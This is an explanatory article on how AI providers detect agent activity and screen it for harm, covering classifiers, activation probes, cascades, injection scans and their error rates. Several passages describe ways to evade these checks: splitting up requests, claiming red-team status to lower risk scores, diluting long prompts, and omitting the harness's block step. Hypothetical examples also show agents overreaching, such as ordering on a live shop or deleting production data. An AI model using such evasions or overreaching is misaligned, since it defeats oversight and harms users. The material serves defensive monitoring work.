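# Usage monitoring classifiers for AI agents: how providers detect that a model is acting on a computer and whether it is doing harm

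## What it means to monitor the use of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing until it has finished a task. Providers, the companies that offer these models, use automated systems to check the traffic for people who use agents to do harm and for agents that do harm nobody asked for. Most of these systems are classifiers, programs that assign a piece of activity to a category of harm or give it a risk score.

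Suppose a user asks an agent to click a button on a website. The user may be a developer testing whether the button works, or the click may be one of thousands that a "click farm" produces on an advertisement so that the advertiser pays for visitors who do not exist. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) uses this example to explain why Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, needed a new way to monitor its agents. The click looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a provider has to use whatever part of the activity reaches its servers to work out who asked for the click, why, and how many other clicks there were.

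### The agent loop

The model never touches the button. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of its developer documentation, the model only emits a structured request, and other software carries it out. The request is a tool call. The software around the model that executes it and returns the result is the harness, which OpenAI's *Computer use* guide likens to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". For the click, the loop runs as follows:

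1. The harness sends a request to the provider with the user's instruction, the developer's own instructions and a list of the tools that the model may call. The provider receives all of it.
2. The model replies with a tool call. In the format of Anthropic's *Computer use tool* this is the name `left_click` and a pair of screen coordinates, for instance 512 and 742. The provider has this too, since its servers produced it.
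3. The harness performs the click, usually on a machine that the customer controls. The provider receives nothing at this point.
4. The harness sends back a result. For a click the word "OK" is enough; a screenshot comes back as an image. The provider receives what the harness chooses to send.
5. The model reads the result and either makes another tool call, which returns the loop to step 3, or ends with a written answer.

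An exchange is one request and its reply, and a session is the series of exchanges and tool calls that belong to one task.

The provider knows least about step 3. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers and so has a record of what they did, but for everything else it depends on the customer's report. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied tool calls by its customers' agents and could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. It believed that many apparent data thefts in the sample were tests.

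The record a provider receives can be hard to interpret. Coordinates such as 512 and 742 are meaningless without the screenshot they refer to. Each new request repeats the earlier messages, so a request late in a task includes much of the session, but developers may drop old screenshots because they are bulky. Google's format helps a little. According to its *Computer use* documentation, a click by a recent Gemini model comes with a stated intent, such as clicking a search box to type a destination, though this is the model's own account of what it is doing. OpenAI's approach for its GPT-6 Astra model makes the record harder to interpret. It recommends that the model write a short program to operate the interface, and because such a program can contain loops, a single tool call may include anywhere from one click to ten thousand.

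### From screening text to watching actions

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a public beta of computer use, which lets a model operate a graphical computer by reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. The announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), mentioned new classifiers to identify when a model was using a computer and whether harm was occurring. According to Anthropic's companion post, *Developing a computer use model*, the model scored 14.9 percent on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks on which people generally score 70 to 75 percent. With a US election two weeks away, Anthropic also monitored requests for election-related activity and nudged the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites.

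OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model in October 2025, with a service that assessed each action before execution (InfoQ, 2025).

Providers had screened chat for years before they began monitoring agents, but chat filters were not enough for the new task. A chat filter detects text that is harmful in itself, such as a threat or instructions for a weapon, so it would find nothing to flag in "Click the blue button." Sumers and colleagues point out that the usual classifiers reduce each exchange to a single number, which hides patterns that are harmful only in the aggregate, such as a click farm. They add that such classifiers detect a fixed set of harms, while nobody knew in 2024 what people would try to do with a model that could operate a computer.

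An agent can also do damage by accident. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that before OpenAI added safeguards, it tested Operator's model on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. In a chat window, the same mistakes would only have produced incorrect text, which the user could have read and ignored.

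It is harder to estimate how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API in late 2025 and early 2026, and 0.8 percent of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude made these ratings from the limited context in each call, and the researchers could not check the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons.

### Where the harm comes from

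The click can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different defences.

Misuse is harm that the user knowingly directs the agent to do, as the operator of a click farm does. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) lists other computer-use cases that worried the company, including fraud through banking software and phishing through communication tools.

Overreach is an action beyond what the user authorised, whether caused by eagerness, error or the agent's own goal. For example, suppose a developer asks an agent for one test click on a private copy of an online shop. The agent overreaches if it finds the copy offline, goes to the live shop and places a real order. Anthropic saw a mild case while recording demonstrations for the 2024 launch, when Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage.

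In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. For example, the page under test might contain invisible text instructing the agent to click every advertisement as well. The attacker is someone other than the user, who is one of the victims.

OpenAI made the same division for Operator by asking whether the user, the model or the website is "misaligned". Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* has a matching list, which places scams next to prompt injection. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* uses a slightly different division, with a separate category for the release of sensitive or harmful information. But that is a kind of damage rather than a cause, and any of the three causes could lead to it.

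The cause of a harmful action matters because the user can help catch a model's mistake or an injected instruction, but is the adversary in cases of deliberate misuse. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as a purchase, and estimated that this cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90 percent. Asking for confirmation can also expose an injected instruction, but it doesn't stop a click farm, because the person running it will approve the action. The traffic doesn't always reveal the cause. If a user asks an agent to test a website and it then clicks fifty advertisements, the user may have lied about the purpose, the agent may have misunderstood the task, or the page may have contained injected instructions.

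### What a classifier judges, and when

A classifier needs a unit to judge. The smallest is a single action, such as a click at a particular spot on a particular screen. Judging actions one at a time lets a provider intervene before the action happens, and it suits actions that are dangerous on their own, such as deleting a mailbox. The next unit is the exchange, which adds the user's request and any history that came with it. With these, a classifier can compare what the user wanted with what the agent is about to do, and so can detect the unauthorised order at the live shop.

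A session shows the order of events. Forty clicks on one advertisement within a single task, for example, look nothing like a test. But providers cannot always assemble sessions. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from its customers' agents into sessions, so its study had to treat each tool call in isolation. It can follow complete sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it built the product.

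The account is the largest of the four units. The operator of a careful click farm can start a new task for every click, so that no single action, exchange or session looks odd. Only the account's total number of clicks reveals the scheme, and the operator can obscure even that by spreading the work over many accounts.

When a check happens depends largely on the unit it examines. A check on an action can happen before the harness performs it. In Google's system, the reply that proposes a click may also include a safety decision that classes the action as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. Microsoft documents three checks whose warnings arrive with the next proposed action. They look for malicious instructions in the screenshot, websites irrelevant to the conversation, and sensitive websites. An advertising network that appears during a checkout test might well trigger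 the check for irrelevant sites. The two website checks need the page's address, which the harness may not supply.

Most checks of this type share that dependence. When the customer's software executes the actions, a provider can attach a warning or withhold the model's next reply, but it cannot stop the software from carrying out an action. Google tells developers that their code should halt on a blocked action. An honest developer will comply, but a click farm operator who wrote the harness has every reason to leave that step out. OpenAI had more control in Operator, its own product, where its monitor could pause the agent directly.

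Reviewing activity afterwards cannot prevent a click, but it gives the reviewer more context. A human or automated reviewer can look at a week of activity and take longer over it than a user waiting for the next click would tolerate. In hierarchical summarisation, which is one such method, a model summarises single exchanges and then condenses those summaries into a report on the whole account. Late detection still stops most of the damage from a fraud that consists of thousands of clicks that each do little harm, but it comes too late to prevent a single irreversible transfer of money.

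### What a provider can do about a flag

A flag is a classifier's mark that something may be harmful, whatever anyone does about it afterwards. The provider then has several options, and it can combine them:

- It can warn the user. It can also put a warning in front of the model: Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the model's standing prompt when a classifier suspects, for example, an attempt to produce spam.
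- It can block, by stopping a reply, pausing the agent or switching off a tool. Before the 2024 launch Anthropic prepared the option of disabling computer use for accounts that showed signs of misuse.
- It can send the request to another model, for instance one that is less capable in the area of concern.
- It can suspend the account or close it for good.
- It can refer the case to a person, who may be the user (asked to confirm an action) or a reviewer on the provider's staff.

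A provider's response should depend on the source of the harm and the strength of the evidence. If a poisoned web page tricked a developer's agent, closing the developer's account punishes the victim. Asking for confirmation does little to stop a fraudster. An unnecessary confirmation takes a user a few seconds, but a mistaken suspension can shut down a business that runs on the agent. Any enforcement threshold therefore trades false positives against false negatives. Anthropic says that its early work on computer use led it to set stricter thresholds than it had used before, but it does not give the values.

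### Measuring the errors

OpenAI published counts for one classifier that illustrate the standard measures. The classifier, a monitor in Operator, checked the screen for signs of prompt injection and paused the agent when it found any. In January 2025, OpenAI tested it on 77 injection attempts from exercises in which testers attacked the system, and on 13,704 harmless screens from normal operation.

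| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection attempts | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Harmless screens | 46 | 13,658 | 13,704 |
| Total | 122 | 13,659 | 13,781 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags, here 46 of 13,704, or 0.34 percent. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag, here 1 of 77, or 1.3 percent. Many documents instead give its complement, recall, which is 99 percent in this case. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 76 of 122, or 62 percent. The base rate is the share of harmful cases among all cases before any screening, here 77 of 13,781, or 0.56 percent.

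OpenAI itself reported a precision of 90 percent. It does not give the make-up of the test behind that number, but the test probably had a smaller share of harmless cases, because the same classifier has lower precision when the base rate is lower. The base rate in the table depends on how many screens of each type OpenAI collected, not on how often real users encounter attacks.

The false negative rate also deserves some suspicion, because it covers only the attacks that somebody has thought to try. During one testing session the attackers found new tricks, and OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79 to 99 percent within a day. Before that, the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks in its test, and the next set of tricks may get past the improved version too.

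Finally, a rate is hard to interpret without knowing its unit. An agent may go through a hundred screens in one task. If a classifier raised false alarms on 0.34 percent of screens and the errors were independent, 29 percent of such tasks would contain at least one false alarm. The true figure is probably lower because consecutive screens resemble each other, but the rate per task matters more to the user whose work is interrupted.

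## How a provider can tell that a model is acting on a computer

A provider has to detect that a model is acting as an agent before a classifier can judge what the agent is doing. How easy this is depends mostly on who wrote the harness. A provider that wrote the harness already knows an agent is running. When a customer wrote it, the provider has to infer this from what the customer's software includes in each request, and a customer who wants to hide an agent can leave out most of the evidence.

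### The provider's own products

The most reliable evidence comes from agents that the provider built. When a request comes from Claude Code, Anthropic knows which harness sent it and which task it belongs to. It also has a record of what the user permitted, which is hard to get otherwise. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and that the share rose above 40 percent by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

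Those figures cover one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering. Claude Code also usually runs on the user's own computer, so Anthropic still depends on tool results to learn what a command did.

### Tools declared in the request

Customers who build their own agents reach the model through the API, the interface through which their software sends requests. Anthropic has defined standard types for the common tools that a request may list. The example in Anthropic's documentation for an agent that works on a desktop has three entries:

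| Tool | Type | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | `computer_toolset_20260801` | none |
| Bash | `bash_20250124` | `bash` |
| Text editor | `text_editor_20250728` | `str_replace_based_edit_tool` |

The computer entry gives Claude 17 actions, including clicking, typing, scrolling and taking a screenshot. The text editor entry lets it change files, and the bash entry lets it enter commands in a shell, the text interface of an operating system. A simple program can find these entries by comparing strings. The customer cannot rename the computer actions or change their format.

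A declaration shows only that the model is allowed to use a tool. The model's reply shows whether it did, because every computer action there carries the label `"toolset_name": "computer"`. A monitor needs this label because a customer's own tool can also be named `left_click`, and a monitor that searched for the name alone might mistake a move in a video game for a click on a real desktop. The monitor also has to recognise an older format that some models and cloud platforms still require, in which the entry has the type `computer_20251124` and the name `computer`.

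Honest developers have good reasons to declare the tool. Claude can already use its format, and classifiers automatically scan its results for prompt injections unless the customer opts out. A click farm operator cares little about either benefit and may prefer a custom tool that attracts less attention.

### Screenshots

Even when an agent has no declared computer tool, a provider may be able to detect computer use from its input. If the agent operates a graphical interface by sight, its requests contain many screenshots. A single screenshot is weak evidence, since people often paste one into a chat to ask what an error message means. A long run of full-screen images, each followed by a reply that names a button or a pair of coordinates, is much stronger evidence. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models from several developers through a single harness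 that gave each model only screenshots and translated its answers into browser commands. This suggests that an agent can operate a browser without any provider's own tool type.

A lack of screenshots is only weak evidence that a model is not acting on a computer. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that some browsing agents read the underlying structure of a web page as text, others look at annotated screenshots, and others use both. Coding agents can do most of their work in text.

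Even when an agent uses the declared tool, a reviewer may not have a screenshot for every action. Claude can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot. The customer's software performs them in order and may send back only the final screenshot. If the click opened the wrong window and the typing went into it, the provider has to infer that from the final screenshot.

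### Custom tools and plain text

Customers define many tools themselves, so the provider has to interpret each call from the tool's name, its description and the call's arguments. A call such as `delete_customer(4411)` is easy to understand, but `run_job(14)` could be anything from a weather report to a bank transfer. The harness determines what a call actually does, so even a tool called `get_weather` could delete files.

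*How are AI agents used?* (2026) used an automated classifier to sort 177,436 public tools by whether they served perception, reasoning or action. The tools were written for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. The classifier also separated tools for a narrow setting, such as one service, from general ones, such as a tool that controls a web browser. The second distinction is useful for monitoring because a browser tool can buy, publish or delete things, and its name gives little indication of which. The study covered only public tools, but providers also have to deal with private ones, whose descriptions may be poor or deliberately misleading.

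Detection is hardest when the request declares no tools. Suppose a customer's program asks the model to reply with one shell command that frees disk space, and then runs whatever comes back. The provider sees only text, and a student who wanted to learn the command could produce exactly the same exchange. The provider might become suspicious if the requests insist on a strict format and error messages come back within seconds, for hours on end, but it would still be guessing. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy leaves out such systems because it counts only tool calls.

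### What stays invisible

A provider that has recognised an agent may still not know whether the harness carried out a tool call, which machine it ran on, who authorised it, or whether it could have affected anything real.

A tool result is only the customer's report of what happened. In sample code from Anthropic's documentation, for example, the click function returns the text "clicked at" and the coordinates without clicking anything, and the screenshot function returns a placeholder image, because the developer has to fill in the real functions. Anyone looking at that image would soon notice the problem, but a customer who wanted to fake results could do so far more convincingly.

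The provider is equally unsure what kind of machine the model is acting on. Anthropic's documentation calls for a sandbox, an isolated environment in which mistakes do no lasting damage, but the customer sets it up. When a request includes the computer tool, the API adds a prompt stating that Claude has access to a "sandboxed computing environment". The wording is the same whether Claude is controlling an isolated test machine or an accountant's laptop, so it isn't evidence of which one Claude is using. The model may have no better information than the provider, and some agents have acted on real systems that their operators had told them were simulated.

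If a person has to approve an action, the customer's software also handles that request. The results in Anthropic's examples have no field for recording the person's answer.

### One command on two machines

Suppose the developer of the online shop asks an agent to clear out old order data, and the model replies with this call:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "name": "bash",
 "input": {"command": "rm -rf /srv/shop/orders"}}
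```

The command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The harness might run it in a disposable container, an isolated environment that the developer made from a copy of the shop and will soon delete. Or it might run it on the production server, which handles the live shop, and delete the customers' orders. A realistic copy uses the same folder names, so the command is identical in both cases. The tool result is identical too, because the command prints nothing when it succeeds. A classifier that saw only this exchange could not tell the two cases apart.

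Earlier messages can help. The instructions may mention a test, the agent may have created the container itself, or an earlier command may have returned the hostname `prod-web-3`. All these clues can mislead. Developers copy test instructions into production, and machines can keep their old names after their use changes. A container may have the live server's disk attached, so an agent that deletes files inside it can destroy real orders. Deleting data on a production server can also be proper, if the owner has moved the shop elsewhere and wants the old machine wiped.

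Blocking every such command would interrupt a lot of routine testing, but accepting any mention of a test would give malicious users an easy excuse. The provider could instruct the model to check which environment it is in before deleting anything. That would probably prevent some accidents, but the answer would come back through the same harness.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic faced the same difficulty with the random sample of nearly one million tool calls in its study of agent autonomy. It had Claude read each call in context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and score it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and a 10 meant the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one meant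 it seemed to be operating independently. Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, so the researchers treat the scores as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements. They grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent. Anthropic considers its estimates of human involvement an upper bound, because its validation showed that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. For example, the transcript of an agent that moderates other people's messages contains human writing even though no human is directing the agent. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, so at least 27 percent of the calls,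 or about 270,000, had no human involvement visible in the traffic.

Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks, falling from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. That may be partly due to the sampling, which gives extra weight to agents that make many small calls, as coding agents do when they repeatedly edit files.

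Most calls scored low for risk. The riskiest of Anthropic's example clusters involved building backdoors, disguised as legitimate features, to steal access keys. It averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Another cluster also involved credential theft disguised as legitimate development, but its description included the words "red team", meaning an authorised test attack. It scored only 3.3 for risk. The label may account for part of the difference, and if so, real attackers could lower their scores by claiming to be testers.

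Anthropic's ratings do not separate tests from actions in production. Anthropic also could not see whether a person reviewed an agent's work later, outside the API traffic, so some agents that looked unsupervised may have been supervised. To protect privacy, Anthropic dropped any cluster with too few calls or too few customers. A scheme run by only one customer would therefore not appear in the results, so the study is a better guide to ordinary use than to rare misuse.

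### What websites can see

Websites can also detect agents from the visits they receive. Wang and colleagues built a test site on which seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Some agents pasted whole passages or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such behaviour and the visitors' browser details detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, detected one. Lugoloobi and colleagues could identify which model was driving an agent, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of up to 96 percent, though a classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another. Agents can also identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, an agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the site checks the signature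 against a public key at a web address that the request names. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the version of 1 September 2026, an Internet Engineering Task Force working draft, in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. They stress that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request, and that an unsigned request proves nothing. Unlike the provider, a site has direct evidence that the action took place. If an agent strays from a test copy of a shop to the live one, the shop's operator knows that an order has arrived, but not that the user had asked only for a test.

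## How requests, tool results and replies are screened during a session

A provider can check an agent's traffic at three points in each turn: when a request arrives, when it brings back a tool result, and while the model writes its reply. Suppose the developer of the online shop asks an agent to look for security flaws in a test copy of the checkout page and to prove that each one is real. The job is routine, but a thief could send the same words about someone else's shop. With every check in place, the request would go through these stages:

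1. The request reaches the provider. A classifier examines the instructions and any earlier messages, and can stop the request before the model writes anything.
2. The model begins a reply containing a tool call that opens the page. A classifier scores the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off. A harness normally waits for a complete tool call before acting, so a flag halfway through the call still comes in time.
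3. The harness opens the page and sends a screenshot back with the next request. Another classifier scans the screenshot for injected instructions.
4. The model continues with the screenshot in its context, and the checks on request and reply run again.
5. If a check raises a flag, the provider warns the model, refuses, hands the request to a weaker model or refers the case to a person.

This sequence combines several sources. Anthropic describes its checks on requests and replies in a research paper and its scan of tool results in developer documentation. Google's main paper on the subject covers only the input.

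### A text classifier trained on a written policy

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tries to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method goes back to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. Anthropic writes a policy, called a constitution, that sets out which content is acceptable. It uses the policy to generate labelled artificial exchanges, then trains a small language model on them to predict whether a new exchange is harmful.

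The original design had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Together they refused 0.38 percent of production traffic and increased the computation needed by 23 percent. Attackers could get past them by disguising or breaking up a request so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful on its own.

Anthropic developed an exchange classifier that judges the prompt first, then scores the reply in small batches of tokens (the word fragments a model produces), using the prompt as context. This context should matter even more for agents, because the purpose of a call such as `run_job(14)` is unclear without the surrounding messages.

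To compare the two designs, Cunningham and colleagues set each to refuse 0.1 percent of the chatbot conversations in the WildChat collection. They asked red-teamers to find a single method for extracting detailed answers to eight weapons questions. A language model graded the answers against a list of points a good answer would contain. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* also include checks for concrete steps and for technical terms used in the right context. The researchers counted a method as a serious bypass if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with answers that earned at least half as many points as an unguarded model's.

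Red-teamers found 13 serious bypasses of the older pair of classifiers in 695,000 attempts and two serious bypasses of the exchange classifier in 226,000, less than half the rate per attempt. But the exchange classifier cost about 50 percent more to run because it used a larger model to check replies.

All eight questions ask for knowledge and none requires the model to operate a computer, so the results don't show whether the same classifier would detect a click farm or an agent that had strayed onto a live server. Those harms are harder to define than instructions for a weapon, and a provider would need a policy and training data for them too.

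### A probe on the model's activations

A language model turns each token it processes into long lists of numbers, one for each layer. These numbers, called activations, carry information about what the text means. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The model already computes them, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the simplest version, a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt:

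```
score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + ... + w · xₙ) / n
```

Here n is the number of tokens, and x₁ is the list of activations for the first token at one layer in the middle of the model. The list w holds one weight for each activation, and w · x₁ is the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by its weight. Training sets the weights, and a constant added to the score, so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. The provider then chooses a threshold and flags every prompt that scores above it.

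Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation a probe needs when it uses every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with four billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about eight billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

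Scoring a reply while the model is still writing it makes the probe harder to train, because the label applies to the complete exchange and a harmful reply may open with a paragraph that could also begin a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 percent on that paragraph. Anthropic instead weights each position in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's score there and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Positions that look harmless then count for very little, while a confident false alarm counts heavily. Anthropic also averages the score over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag.

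The best probe missed roughly 1.4 percent of the attacks in a set of about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. It did almost as well as a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, when the researchers set both to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did. The researchers also cut off the exchanges at 20,000 tokens, which a working agent can easily exceed.

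Long prompts were the main problem for Google's probes. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose this area partly because attack requests resemble both defensive security work and ordinary programming. Security experts wrote or labelled some of the test prompts, and language models generated others. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly program code, with a short request before or after the code or, in some of the attack prompts, inside it.

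The table compares the simple averaging probe, the probe the researchers selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier with a fixed instruction. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Short coding requests | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Short security questions | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
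| Security conversations over several turns | 8.20 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| Long coding requests | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Long attacks | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Published jailbreak methods | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attacks disguised by a model | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The averaging probe missed nearly all the long attacks because the harmless code diluted them. Suppose each harmful token scores 10 and each harmless token scores −1. A prompt with 100 of each averages 4.5, which is clearly suspicious. If the same 100 harmful tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code alone.

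The selected probe avoids this by calculating a weighted average within each ten-token window and using the highest average. However, a longer prompt gives harmless passages more chances to score high. Another probe that relied on the highest score missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost.

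The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, which are probably closest to what a monitor of agents would face. Its overall error was only 2.64 percent, but the researchers weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they calculated that figure. They give good reasons for this, since real attacks are rare and ordinary requests are not, but it means that a probe can miss many attacks and still have a low overall error.

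Google used the findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini products. The published errors were measured on the test sets, so they don't show how many attacks the deployed probes miss. Kramár and colleagues also say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Cascades

A provider can save money by screening everything with a cheap classifier and running an expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. A flag from the cheap classifier doesn't interrupt anyone, so the provider can tolerate many false alarms at that stage. The two-stage check on actions in Claude Code is based on the same reasoning.

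In OpenAI's version, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first determines whether an exchange concerns a dangerous field such as biology. If it does, the system runs a second classifier that uses more compute, which it skips for other exchanges, such as a request for a cake recipe. The second classifier can be a reasoning model, which works through the exchange and the policy before giving its classification. For example, a student's question about proteins would pass the topic filter, and the reasoning model would then classify it as harmless.

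A topic filter looks for a subject, which is easier to recognise than an intention. It suits biology, which makes up a small part of most traffic. It would rule out less traffic when screening for cyberattacks, because so much of what agents do is programming. It would be little use against overreach, because an agent can exceed its instructions on any subject, even while booking a flight.

The first classifier also limits what the system can catch. If it passed on 95 percent of harmful exchanges and the reasoning model flagged 90 percent of those, the cascade would catch 85.5 percent. Improving the reasoning model could not raise that above 95 percent. The provider therefore has to set the first classifier's threshold low enough that it misses very few harmful exchanges, even if much of what it passes on is harmless.

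Anthropic's first cascade used two text classifiers. The smaller one, about a third of the size of the larger, processed all traffic and sent about 10 percent of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier therefore used about 77 percent of the cascade's compute. Replacing it with a probe saved most of that.

Anthropic built a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes, whereas two text classifiers often fail on the same exchange.

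Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, with cost as a percentage of what the older pair of classifiers required:

| System | Cost | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
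| Probe followed by a text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the evidence for better protection in the last row is weak. At the rate red-teamers got past the older pair, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious bypasses on average. If bypasses occurred independently, chance alone would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. The test conditions also differed, because Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards for red-teamers when it tested the first cascade. No method found in the official tests of either cascade got the model to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts working outside the bounty programme found such methods for the cascade of two text classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

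The refusal rate for the final system comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05 percent, or one query in 2,000. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so at most 0.05 percent of traffic would have been wrongly refused. The rate does not show what share of the flags were false.

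Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends it to Gemini for a decision only if the score falls in between. When Kramár and colleagues sent the most uncertain 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error fell below that of either classifier alone. They also report that a cascade of probe and Flash can make fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, they warn that the error bars for most of these combinations overlap, so the ranking could change with more data.

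### Scanning tool results for injected instructions

The classifiers described so far look for harmful requests and replies, but an injected instruction may not be harmful in itself. "Click every advertisement on this page" would be an ordinary request from a user, but it is an attack when it comes from the page. A scan for injections therefore has to consider a text's source as well as its content.

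Anthropic automatically scans what its computer use tools return, including screenshots. If a classifier finds a possible prompt injection, the system steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it. In the checkout test, Claude might tell the developer that the page contains an instruction to click the advertisements and ask whether to follow it. The developer would say no, and Claude could continue the test.

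This response is milder than that of OpenAI's monitor in Operator, which paused the agent. It does less damage when the flag is wrong, but leaves the decision partly to the model the attacker is trying to deceive. Anthropic trains Claude to resist injections, but warns in its documentation that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Developers still have to keep the agent away from sensitive data and accounts.

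The harness may carry out a batch of several actions before it returns a screenshot for Anthropic to scan. A single batch can complete a whole multistep operation, so the documentation advises developers who ask a person to approve important actions to do so before each one.

Customers can switch off the scan by contacting Anthropic's support team. The documentation gives the example of an agent that works without a human in the loop. If such an agent stops to ask a question, nobody may be there to answer, so a false alarm could hold up the task until someone notices. But switching off the scan also removes one defence from the kind of agent that most needs protection, since nobody is watching when it obeys a malicious page.

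In its description of the scan, Anthropic gives no false positive or false negative rate and doesn't say whether the scan covers results from tools that customers define themselves, such as a program that fetches email. Customers deciding whether to opt out therefore have little basis for weighing the interruptions against the attacks prevented.

### Handing the request to a less capable model

Instead of refusing a flagged request, the provider can send it to a model that is less capable in the area of concern. A refusal ends the conversation and can leave an agent's task half finished, whereas the weaker model can still give a legitimate user some help while limiting what an attacker can get. False alarms therefore do less harm, so the provider can flag more requests than it could if every flag led to a refusal.

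Switching to a weaker model works only when the danger depends on the model's ability. If a thief wants an agent to find an unknown flaw in a payment system, a weaker model may well fail. The switch would make little difference to a click farm, since almost any model can click an advertisement.

Fallback is harder to manage in an agent's session than in a chat. The weaker model takes over a task that another model has planned and partly carried out, and it may make mistakes that the original model would have avoided. If it misunderstands which machine it is working on, the safeguard itself could cause an accident. Each new request also includes the passage that triggered the flag. Unless the provider accounts for this, the passage can trigger the classifier again at every later step, and the weaker model will finish the task.

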